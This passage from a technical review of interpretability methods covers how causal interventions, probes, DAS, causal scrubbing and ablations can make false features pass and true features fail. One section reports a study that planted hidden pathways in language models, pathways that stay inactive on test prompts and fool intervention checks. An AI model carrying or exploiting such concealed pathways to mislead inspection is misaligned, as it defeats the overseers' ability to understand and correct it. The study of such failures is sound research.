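They computed the direction, θ, by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. Probes are more often trained with logistic regression. But if truth overlaps with another feature, logistic regression tilts the direction to reduce interference from that feature, which improves classification but means the direction no longer matches the truth feature. In the experiments, the difference of averages classified statements about as well as logistic regression and had a larger effect on the model's answers.

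The flip adds θ to the activations of false statements. Let D be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over many statements, and let D* be the same after the edit. The normalised effect is

(D*_false − D_false) / (D_true − D_false).

The effect is 0 if the edit does nothing and 1 if the model labels false statements as true as confidently as it does true ones. For example, if D is −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, an edit that raises D for false statements to 0.3 has an effect of 0.9/1.2 = 0.75. The opposite flip subtracts θ from true statements and exchanges the roles of the two groups. Marks and Tegmark made the models treat false statements as true and true statements as false. However, their score has no isolation part. It measures whether the model now labels "Chicago is in Canada" as true, but not whether it would also say that people in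 Chicago pay in Canadian dollars.

The direction could also track how probable the text is rather than whether it is true. In simple statements about cities, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the log probability that Llama-2-70B gave the statement, and in statements about Spanish words the correlation was 0.95. Negation reversed the correlations, to −0.63 and −0.89. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model still gives "France" the highest probability of any country. The direction could also track close association, as between Beijing and China, which likewise goes with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones. Averaging over plain and negated statements reduces the influence of either property.

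The models did not always represent truth in the same way across topics. In Llama-2-13B, the direction from false to true statements of the form "x is larger than y" was opposite to the direction for "x is smaller than y". In the 70B model, the two directions were the same. A direction learned from one kind of sentence may therefore be something narrower than truth, especially in a smaller model.

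In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) offer one explanation of why a model would learn such a direction. They trained a one-layer transformer on artificial data in which true statements tend to occur with other true statements, and false with false. The model first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false, which helped it predict what came next. If large models learn in the same way, the direction might partly represent "this text is reliable" rather than "this statement is true". A true statement from a habitual liar could help distinguish the two, because the statement is true but the text around it is unreliable.

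### Did the edit do what it was meant to do?

When a flip has no effect, the model may not use the feature, or the edit may have failed to change it. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) checks the edit separately. It studies how BERT fills the gap in sentences such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb should be "locks" because "boy" is singular, even though "keys" is plural. The experimenter edits the activation so that it represents a plural subject, then uses two further probes, trained on other sentences, to test whether the edited activation represents the subject and the other noun as singular or plural.

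Completeness = 1 − δ(P_after, P_goal)

Selectivity = 1 − δ(Q_after, Q_before)/m

Reliability = 2 × Completeness × Selectivity / (Completeness + Selectivity)

P and Q are the probe's probabilities for the subject and the other noun, respectively. The distance δ is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and m is the largest change possible from the starting point. Suppose the edit raises the probability that the subject is plural to 0.9, where the goal is 1, so completeness is 0.9. If the probability that the other noun is plural falls from 0.8 to 0.6, then δ is 0.2, m is 0.8, and selectivity is 0.75. Reliability is about 0.82. (This selectivity is not the ratio of the same name in *From Isolation to Entanglement*.)

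These are the scores for three of the six methods in BERT's final layer, each at its most reliable strength:

| Method | What it does to the activation | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Moves it to the other side of linear probes' boundaries | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Adjusts it using the gradient of a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Removes the directions that linear probes use | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

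Stronger edits were more complete but did more damage to the other noun, and no method was reliable in every layer. Gradient methods such as FGSM did best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did best in layers 10 to 12. The trade-off may be less severe with better methods. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) introduces a method, HDMI, and applies the same scores to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. HDMI reached perfect completeness and beat AlterRep and two gradient methods on reliability in nearly every set of test sentences.

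AlterRep and INLP used the same probes, so the difference in their results comes from their aims. AlterRep gives the subject a different grammatical number, while INLP is meant to remove number entirely. No English sentence has a subject without number, and Canby and colleagues suspect that removal scores so badly because neither the model nor the probes ever learned what such an activation should look like. This is a reason to prefer flips to ablations, and not to read much into an ablation that has no effect if the information was still there afterwards.

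An experimenter needs both completeness and RAVEL's cause score. Completeness describes what a probe can read after the edit, and a probe can read things that the model doesn't use. But if an edit leaves the output unchanged, that is much better evidence against a feature when the edit was complete than when it was incomplete.

### What should change along with the concept

All these scores depend on a list of things that should stay the same. For the sentence about the boy and the keys, the list follows from grammar, and for the Othello board it followed from the rules of the game. For most concepts, somebody has to write the list, which is hard because changing one concept can require changing others. A city that moves from France to Japan must also move from Europe to Asia, but it is unclear whether its inhabitants should start speaking Japanese.

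RAVEL requires the language to stay the same when the country changes, because it aims to find a part of the activation that carries only the country. This is reasonable, since language does not follow strictly from country, and a model could well store "people in Paris speak French" as a separate fact about Paris. But it is also reasonable to require the opposite. If later layers work out the language from the country, the language has to change too, as the allergy warning does when "mouse" replaces "bear". Huang and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks for editing facts in language models, RippleEdits and MQuAKE, do take such entailments into account.

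The choice can determine the result. For example, two candidates for "country" might have the following effects. Each number is the percentage of prompts whose answer switches to the source city's value. All other answers stay the same.

| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 90 | 90 |
| Continent | 90 | 10 |
| Language | 80 | 10 |
| Latitude | 10 | 10 |
| **Score if only the country should change** | **65** | **90** |
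| **Score if continent and language should follow** | **88** | **63** |

The first score is RAVEL's. For candidate 1, the isolation score is the average of 10, 20 and 90, which is 40, and averaging that with the cause score of 90 gives 65. The second score counts continent and language as intended changes, so the cause score is the average of 90, 90 and 80, and isolation is measured only on latitude. With a pass mark of 80, each candidate passes under one rule and fails under the other, even though the model and the experiment are the same.

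The right rule depends on how the model computes a city's language, which the experimenter usually doesn't know. Choosing better pairs of cities can help. With Paris and Tokyo, a change from French to Japanese could mean that the swap copied Tokyo's language along with its country, or that the model inferred the language from "Japan". Using Tokyo as the base and Montreal as the source separates these explanations. If the model still answers "Japanese", it stores the language elsewhere. An answer of "French" suggests that the swap also copied Montreal's own language, which is a real failure of isolation. An answer of "English" suggests that the model inferred the language from "Canada", as it should if it uses the country feature to work out the language. RAVEL's isolation score would count "French" and "English" as the same mistake.

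Such pairs don't exist for every concept. Without them, the experimenter can still list in advance which attributes should change, then report the result for each attribute as well as the average. Readers who would have chosen a different list can then work out whether the candidate still passes.

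## How a false feature can pass

A candidate feature can pass a flip test even if the network doesn't rely on it when processing real inputs. The test shows that the network can respond to a change in the candidate as the claim predicts, but that response may come through a pathway that only the intervention activates. Some tests are also so easy that both true and false candidates pass.

### The subspace illusion

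Suppose that a review network has a layer with two neurons. The first is 1 for praise and −1 for a complaint, but no later computation reads it. The second is 0 for every real review, although it would affect the verdict if it ever changed. The network gets its information about praise from a connection that bypasses this layer and carries a number s, which is also 1 for praise and −1 for a complaint. It recommends the product when

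score = s + 2h₂

is positive, where h₂ is the second neuron's value. On real reviews, this layer plays no part in the verdict.

An experimenter now tests the direction (1, 1)/√2 as a candidate for "praise". The base is a favourable review with activation (1, 0), and the source is a complaint with activation (−1, 0). Their values along the direction are 1/√2 and −1/√2, so the swap lowers the base's value by √2:

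(1, 0) − √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, −1).

The score falls from 1 to 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1, and the verdict flips as predicted. The first neuron supplied the difference between the reviews, and the second passed it on to the output. Swapping either neuron alone leaves the score at 1, because swapping the first gives (−1, 0) and the second is 0 for both reviews.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda call this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). In their terms, the first neuron's direction is disconnected and the second's is dormant. They expect the problem mainly in MLP layers, which compute a long list of hidden values and then use a matrix to turn it into a shorter one. In GPT-2 small, the matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation are disconnected.

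Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in the name task described earlier, where GPT-2 small must complete a sentence with the name that has appeared only once. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use this to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them but seems to contribute little. Using DAS, which learns directions from pairs of inputs, they found one direction for name order in this MLP's hidden activation and another in the residual stream just after it. The table shows how much each swap reduced the log odds of the right name over the wrong one. A reduction above 100 percent means that the model favors the wrong name on average.

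| What they swapped | Fall in preference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the preference for the right name, yet swapping one direction inside it removed almost half of that preference. Most of this effect depended on the disconnected part of the direction, as in the two-neuron example. The residual direction kept nearly all of its effect in the same comparison. (Every direction in the residual stream matters to some later component, so there "disconnected" means that the three main name-copying heads don't read it.)

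Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect. This is probably their best evidence, because a direction that exists regardless of the weights can't show what the model learned.

In GPT-2 XL, a larger model, Makelov and colleagues found MLP directions that could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Again, the effect disappeared without the disconnected part, and swapping the whole MLP activation did almost nothing. This may explain why ROME, a method that changes a fact by making a small edit to an MLP's output matrix, works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. They showed that in layers 20 to 35, ROME's edits are close to an intervention on a single direction, which could work through a dormant pathway. A successful edit therefore doesn't show where the model stores the fact.

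They recommend running DAS on the residual stream, because no information from earlier layers at that position can bypass it, and checking the resulting direction in other ways. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice and adds a safeguard by looking for subspaces whose values are nearly independent. In the two-neuron example, the values along (1, 1) and (1, −1) are always equal on real reviews, so the method would not split the activation into those two directions.

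### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several of the researchers who developed DAS, disagreed. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, they argue that the check for a disconnected part can reject good directions. They use Makelov's own toy network, which is like the two-neuron example but has a third neuron that carries s. For an input x, the activation is (x, 0, x) and the output is 2h₂ + h₃ = x. Makelov and colleagues treat the third neuron as the true feature, but its direction, (0, 0, 1), has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). If the base is 1 and the source is 5, swapping the third neuron changes the output to 5, while swapping along the remainder changes it only to 1.8. Removing the disconnected part therefore removes 80 percent of the true feature's effect, which makes the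 feature look like an illusion.

This result depends on the remainder's length, which Wu and colleagues left at about 0.45, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescaled such vectors to length one. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the problem worse, but in this network it restores the full effect. It does the same for the illusory direction, because the output depends on only one direction in the activation and both remainders point along it. We therefore can't tell from the toy network whether the check is reliable in a real model.

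Another objection is that the MLP direction flipped only 4.2 percent of predictions, in a model that normally gets about 92 percent right, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that a swap could halve the log odds by lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, which changes nothing in practice. That is a fair warning about the measure, but the effect here was larger. The model's average odds in favour of the right name were about 33 to 1, so the swap lowered them to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several components usually contribute to such a signal, and that three with an effect this large would change the answer.

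Wu and colleagues' criticism of the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction trained this way only has to make the model return one particular answer, and it probably wouldn't work for other facts. The experiment shows that dormant pathways can change answers, but it doesn't show that they would mislead a careful experimenter who tested on new facts.

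The deeper disagreement is about what counts as a part of the network. In the two-neuron example, one could say that (1, 1) and (1, −1) are both real praise features whose effects always cancel. Wu and colleagues think that interpretability methods should be able to discover such facts about a network. Makelov and colleagues accept that rotating the axes of their toy network can make the true and illusory directions exchange roles. In a transformer, however, the rotation would have to mix an MLP's neurons with the residual stream, which has a different function. They also find it implausible that every MLP between two communicating components contains a pair of features that cancel out. Makelov and colleagues' position seems more convincing for claims about what the network does on real inputs. But the two groups agree that the model represents name order in the residual stream. When Wu and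 colleagues repeated the experiment, they flipped 70 percent of predictions with a residual direction and 4 percent with an MLP direction.

Two rows of the table also suggest a simple check: compare the effect of swapping the learned direction with the effect of swapping the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that if an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part sum, to a first approximation, to the effect of swapping everything. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest changes the output in the opposite direction. In the two-neuron example, swapping along (1, 1) lowers the score by 2, swapping along (1, −1) raises it by 2, and swapping both neurons leaves it unchanged.

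DAS tends to find such parts because its usual training objective keeps rewarding a larger effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on the last activation before the output, where swapping the whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. On a sentiment task in six small models, swapping only the directions learned by DAS moved the output 2.0 to 4.8 times as far as replacing the input did. When they changed the objective to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared. An excess doesn't prove that a feature is false, since the residual direction in the name task also had a larger effect than the whole residual stream. But a larger effect is not better evidence that a feature is true. The MLP result is more suspicious because swapping the whole MLP activation had no effect in the predicted direction.

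### Maps that can fit anything

DAS can swap only along straight directions. A more flexible method applies an invertible function φ to the activations, swaps some of the resulting numbers, and converts the result back:

h′ = φ⁻¹(swap(φ(h_b), φ(h_s))).

DAS is the special case in which φ is a rotation. If φ is itself a neural network, it can also find features that lie along curves, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this freedom can make the test meaningless. With no limit on how complex φ may be, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that satisfies five conditions:

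1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
2. Different inputs always have different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

A false feature can pass, roughly, because φ can work like a lookup table. Every input has its own activation, so φ can encode which input each part of a swapped activation came from. Most of these combinations never occur on real inputs, so φ⁻¹ can map each one to whichever activation produces the output that the algorithm requires. The network then gives the right answer after every swap, even though φ is carrying out the algorithm instead of the network.

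The experiments show that this happens in practice. One task, on which Geiger and colleagues had first tried DAS, was to compare two pairs of objects. With linear maps, the algorithm that checks each pair separately fitted the early layers of a small network much better than the third layer. With nonlinear maps, it fitted every layer almost perfectly, so the results no longer seemed to show where the network stores the comparison. The most complex map reached over 80 percent accuracy even on a network with random weights.

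Sutter and colleagues also tried a version of the name task on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learned the task, but nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm with all of them, and did so perfectly before the models were trained. So the maps succeeded even where the fifth condition did not hold. Linear maps tracked the largest model's ability more closely as it learned.

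The maps could not fit every algorithm. One algorithm, which copies the first object and does everything else in a single step, stayed near 50 percent with every map tested, probably because the maps were too small. A nonlinear map for the name task failed when the test sentences contained names that were not in its training data. Testing on new sentences with familiar names had not exposed the problem. An experimenter who uses a flexible map should therefore hold out whole values of the variable, such as names or cities, as well as individual prompts.

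The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps, but this could exclude true features. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (August 2025) notes that small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences use clearly nonlinear representations. But when it was published, nobody had found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model. Starting with linear maps is therefore reasonable, as long as researchers don't conclude that a feature is absent just because linear maps fail to find it.

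Linear maps can still produce false passes. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one neuron to an ordinary language model. The neuron records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female, but it has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the output. The model already has a direction that determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. Suppose the candidate feature is a direction halfway between the neuron's direction and this one. Replacing the candidate's value for "the man next to the counter" with its value for "the woman next to the counter" could then change "is" to "are", as if the model used gender to choose between singular and plural verbs.

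Unlike in the subspace illusion, the model uses the verb direction on ordinary sentences, so a search for dormant directions would miss the problem. DAS, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations, found such "parasite features" in pretrained models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and the addition of two-digit numbers. In the gender example, the error is easy to catch because, under the supposed rule, the model would also write "the woman next to the counter are" without any intervention, and it doesn't. An experimenter should check the model's ordinary outputs against the rule before looking at any swaps, although this won't help when the false algorithm gives the right answers on ordinary inputs.

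### Activations that real inputs never produce

In the two-neuron example, the swap produced (0, −1), which no review would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, argue that such off-distribution activations are common even when nobody has searched for an unusual direction. Suppose the real activations for some class fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, √2 from the centre. They proved that swapping coordinates eventually produces a point outside the real activations for almost any shape except a box aligned with the axes. They also measured activations after three common procedures: adding a difference of averages, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and DAS. In each case, the changed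 activations differed from the real ones by more than real activations differ from one another.

An unusual activation is often harmless. If later layers ignore the direction in which it is unusual, nothing else changes. If they use only the sign of a feature, an unusually large value has the same effect as a normal one of the same sign. In the first toy review network, a praise value of −45 leads to the same verdict as −5. But whether the unusual value matters depends on the claim being tested. An experimenter may correctly conclude that the verdict depends on the sign of the praise value and still be wrong about which neurons pass it on.

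Grant and colleagues show how this can happen in a small network that distinguishes class A from class B. It converts an activation (a, b, c, d) into three units:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(b − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(a + b − c − d)

The network chooses A if their sum is positive. There are only four real inputs, two from each class. The experimenter tries to turn B into A by adding the average activation for A minus the average for B, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

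| Input | Activation | Units | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| A, second case | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| B, first case | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B, second case | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B, first case, after steering | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| B, second case, after steering | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |

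Both answers flip, but the first flips only because of u₃, which is 0 for every real input. Someone who recorded only the answers would count both as successes and miss this hidden pathway.

The same edit can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third answer, C, and an extra number that favours it. The unedited network never chooses C when this number is below 1. After the first steering edit, it chooses C whenever the number exceeds 0.75. An experimenter who had tried only values below 0.75 would have concluded that the edit affected only the choice between A and B.

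A partial remedy is to add a penalty to DAS. If a swap should produce an activation that represents "French" and "praise", the penalty grows with the distance between the swapped activation and the average of real activations for French praise. In an experiment on a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought swapped activations closer to real ones without lowering accuracy. In an artificial task, directions trained with a version of the penalty also worked better on new classes. But the penalty doesn't distinguish harmless differences from harmful ones, and an activation close to the real ones can still switch on a hidden pathway.

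In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) investigated how serious this limitation is by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. After each successful intervention, Liu and Chen switched the pathways off. If the answer changed back, the intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

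Liu and Chen then tested whether distance from real activations could identify successes that came from the wrong mechanism. They scored each measure by the chance that it ranks one of these false successes as more unusual than a genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5. On a task where the models choose "he" or "she", distance to the nearest real activations scored 0.21 to 0.46, which means the false successes were usually closer to real activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can trigger a planted pathway, while flipping the answer through the genuine mechanism often takes a larger one.

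A better check used the activity of later layers. They recorded the range of values each later neuron takes on real prompts with the same answer. They then repeated the intervention while keeping every neuron within its range, and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. This check scored 0.82 to 1.00 for pathways that drove individual neurons outside their normal range. It was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, scoring 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. Comparing whole patterns of activity helped in some models but not others.

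These experiments also bear on the dispute over the subspace illusion, because they show that DAS can exploit hidden pathways if a model has them. When the planted pathways were of the easily detected type, 81 to 100 percent of DAS's successes on the "he" or "she" task depended mainly on them. A penalty on unusual activity in later layers reduced this share in GPT-2 from nearly all to less than 5 percent, while DAS still succeeded in 87 to 89 percent of cases. But when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the genuine direction, it found some false successes even with the penalty.

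It is less clear whether ordinary models have such pathways. In these models, at most 0.8 percent of successes with standard interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. When Liu and Chen kept DAS away from the most obvious directions in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 percent of its successes on a grammar task looked suspicious, but they could not confirm the cause because the model had no planted pathways. Their check also detected at most 2.6 percent of the cases in which planted pathways kept every neuron within its normal range, so the low figures for ordinary models are evidence only against pathways that push neurons outside that range.

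### Hypotheses that a test cannot separate

A test can also be too weak even if the intervention works exactly as intended. Causal scrubbing, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research developed, illustrates this well because it was meant to be demanding. The experimenter writes down a hypothesis as a graph of computations and matches each step to a part of the network. The method then replaces activations in every way that should make no difference if the hypothesis is true:

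1. If a part is supposed to be irrelevant, its activation comes from a randomly chosen input.
2. If a part is supposed to compute some property, its activation comes from another input with the same value of that property.
3. The method repeats this for the inputs to each part, back to the start of the network.
4. It compares the network's average loss before and after the replacements.

Suppose we hypothesise that the toy review network's verdict depends only on praise. Replacing the activation of a favourable French review with that of a favourable English one doesn't change the verdict, so the loss stays the same. If we had hypothesised that only language matters, the method would have replaced the activations of some favourable French reviews with those of French complaints, and the loss would have risen.

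Researchers tested causal scrubbing on small computational graphs they had written. One graph adds four digits in a fixed order, and they tried all 24 orders as hypotheses. The correct order had a loss of 0, as did the one that swaps only the first two digits, since both give the same partial sums. The more partial sums a hypothesis got wrong, the higher its loss, so the method worked as it should on this task.

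Causal scrubbing can fail to detect that a hypothesis is incomplete. One computational graph takes two digits from 1 to 9 and checks whether 1/x₀ < 1/x₁. The hypothesis was that it checks whether x₀ > x₁. The loss was 0, because the two calculations always agree on positive numbers. The hypothesis correctly describes the graph's output on these inputs, but it doesn't reveal that the graph takes reciprocals. On other inputs the results can differ. With x₀ = 2 and x₁ = −1, the hypothesis gives "true" and the graph gives "false". Causal scrubbing can expose such a difference only if the hypothesis describes the intermediate steps or the test inputs include cases where the calculations disagree.

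A more serious failure is that causal scrubbing can accept a hypothesis that is wrong even on the test inputs. This happens when the replacements improve the loss on some inputs and worsen it on others by the same amount. Suppose a network receives two coin flips, a and b, and must predict a third, c. It always outputs a, so it is right half the time. Someone proposes that it outputs b. Causal scrubbing then replaces a with its value from a random input, and the network is still right half the time. The average loss hasn't changed, so the hypothesis passes, although it predicts the wrong output on half of all inputs. The researchers found that such cancellation mainly occurs when a network performs imperfectly, as most real networks do.

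One remedy is to compare losses input by input before averaging, so that improvements on some inputs don't cancel out damage on others. Another is to compare the outputs themselves, but then a hypothesis has to account for every random fluctuation in the output, even if the experimenter only wants to explain why the network performs well on average. A third is to choose the replacements that make the hypothesis look worst. In the coin example, one would always pick a value of a that makes the prediction wrong, and the network's accuracy would fall to zero. If the hypothesis were true, no permitted replacement could have had this effect. But a worst case gives less information about how wrong a hypothesis is.

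One of the developers of causal scrubbing regretted that they had presented it as a test of hypotheses. He would rather have said that it derives a strong prediction from a hypothesis, which the experimenter can compare with what the network does. If the prediction fails, something is wrong with the hypothesis, but a successful prediction doesn't rule out other hypotheses that lead to the same prediction.

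A more extreme intervention doesn't necessarily separate these hypotheses. In another study, researchers compared candidate circuits in a small network, each a subset of its neurons and connections that might explain its behaviour. They changed neurons in both the full network and a candidate circuit and checked whether the outputs changed in the same way. With normal values, one of the two leading candidates matched the full network slightly better than the other, but most of the candidates passed when the values were extreme. This is probably because the network uses the function tanh, whose output always lies between −1 and 1. Since tanh(5) and tanh(50) are both almost exactly 1, large changes push different circuits into the same state and hide the differences between them.

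The researchers then changed neurons outside the candidate circuits in the full network. If a circuit was a complete explanation, these neurons should not have mattered. Setting them to normal values had little effect on the output, so both leading candidates passed, but extreme values changed the output so much that every candidate failed. That failure is hard to interpret because neurons that contribute nothing on real inputs may still disrupt the output when set to values they never normally take.

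## How a true feature can fail

A network may use a feature even if ablating it leaves the output unchanged. The network may have a second copy of the feature, later layers may make up for the loss, or the intervention may have changed too little of it to matter.

### Two copies of one feature

Suppose a network that reads product reviews has two neurons, a and b. Both neurons are 1 for praise and 0 for a complaint, and the network recommends the product when max(a, b) is above 0.5.

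| Intervention on a favourable review | a | b | max(a, b) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | Recommend |
| Ablate a | 0 | 1 | 1 | Recommend |
| Ablate b | 1 | 0 | 1 | Recommend |
| Ablate both | 0 | 0 | 0 | Don't recommend |

If the experimenter started from praise and tested one neuron at a time, neither would seem to matter, although together they determine the verdict. Starting from a complaint would reveal both neurons, because setting either one to 1 changes the verdict.

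Most of these tests assume that C causes E only if E would not have happened without C, and Mueller (2024) traces the problem to this definition in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*. When two causes are each enough to produce E, neither meets the condition, because the other would still produce E. Mueller adds that a feature can affect a second feature, and the second can affect the output, without the first having any effect on the output. In the small language model Pythia 70M, a previous analysis had found a latent that promotes the next item in a sequence, but had not found what activates it. Mueller measured effects on that latent instead of on the output, and found earlier latents for particular numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences.

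Copies can also be spread over time. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) examines a model that takes 32 frames of heart ultrasound and estimates how much of its blood the ventricle pumps out with each beat. Removing the ventricle from the whole clip indicated that the model uses it, but removing it from only the two frames that experts had annotated had no more effect than removing a control region. Someone who edits a language model at only one token or layer can miss a feature in the same way.

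### Self-repair in language models

In the name task, three attention heads in GPT-2 small copy the right name to the output. Earlier researchers had found eight "backup" heads that do more of this work when the main three are missing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the margin between the right and wrong names' logits (the scores a model converts into probabilities). Ablating the three main heads lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the backup heads' contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

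In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They ablated whole attention layers on 1,209 prompts about facts and compared each layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred token. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they ablate the layer and let everything after it respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, which is surprising because damage can spread. For layers around the middle of the model, later layers restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. Some of this came from a later attention layer that contributed more, and the rest came from late MLP layers, which normally lower the preferred token's logit but lowered it less after the ablation.

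*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) repeated the comparison with single attention heads and ordinary text. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head.

Perhaps 30 percent of the effect came from normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before the model computes its logits. Suppose the right token has a logit of 8, of which one head supplies 0.5. Removing the head leaves 7.5 but also makes the residual stream slightly smaller, so normalisation scales up what remains by, say, 2 percent, to 7.65. The head then seems to have contributed 0.35 instead of 0.5, although no other component has replaced its contribution.

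"Repair" may be the wrong word for much of the rest too. Suppose one component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that self-repair generally works like this. Ahmad and colleagues asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers weakened this signal in steps and measured how later units' contributions changed. Of 81 units, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, whereas a backup that switches on should do nothing until the signal is weak enough. Of those 68, 52 were "counterweights", which supported the right answer more (or opposed it less) as the signal weakened.

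This account also fits the name task fairly well. Seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same pattern, and all seven were counterweights. The backup heads contributed 0.57 before any ablation, so they were not all dormant. But most of the evidence comes from one true-or-false task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose output weights favour or suppress words about truth, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere. Under either account, ablating a part can change the output by much less than the part contributes in a normal run.

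### The replacement value

An ablation replaces the original value with another, and the choice of replacement can determine the result. Suppose a neuron's value is 6 for true statements and 4 for false ones, and later layers use how far it is above or below 5. Setting the neuron to 5 removes this information. Setting it to 0 puts it five times as far below the midpoint as a real false statement does. The model may then reject true statements, but it will still reject false ones, perhaps more confidently. An experimenter who tested only false statements would see no damage and might conclude that the model doesn't use the neuron. Ahmad and colleagues call standard ablations uncontrolled doses because the data determine how far each one moves the signal.

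The average is a better choice for this neuron, but it can also fail. If someone tests the first toy review network only on French reviews, the average French value is 5, so replacing each value with the average changes nothing. Using a value from a random input can also hide part of the effect. Two of the four reviews contain praise, so half of the replacements leave a favourable review's praise value unchanged, which reduces the average effect.

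*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, explains that zero ablation removes both a head's average output and its variation around that average, while mean ablation removes only the variation. In preliminary tests, the feasible versions of mean ablation often barely distinguished between groups of heads. Zero ablation is easier to justify for SAE latents because, as Mueller notes, zero is their default value.

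Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the damage from an ablation into "deletion", the loss of information about the input, and "spoofing", the confusion that the replacement causes. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that does the least damage on average. For the median component on the name task, this constant did 11 percent as much damage as zero ablation, 33 percent as much as mean ablation, and 18 percent as much as random replacement, so most of the damage measured by these standard methods was spoofing.

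Spoofing mainly makes parts look more important than they are, but optimal ablation, which replaces a part's output with the constant that harms performance least, can make a true feature look unimportant. If 95 percent of the test reviews are favourable, a model whose sentiment feature is replaced with a constant meaning "praise" still classifies nearly all of them correctly. A small effect from optimal ablation is therefore weak evidence against a feature that rarely varies in the test data.

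### Latents that cover only part of a feature

An SAE can divide a feature among several latents, so ablating one of them may leave most of the feature in place. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this with a spelling task in which Gemma-2-2B had to name the first letter of a word after seeing a few examples. For each letter, they trained a probe on the activations at the word and compared it with the best-matching SAE latent.

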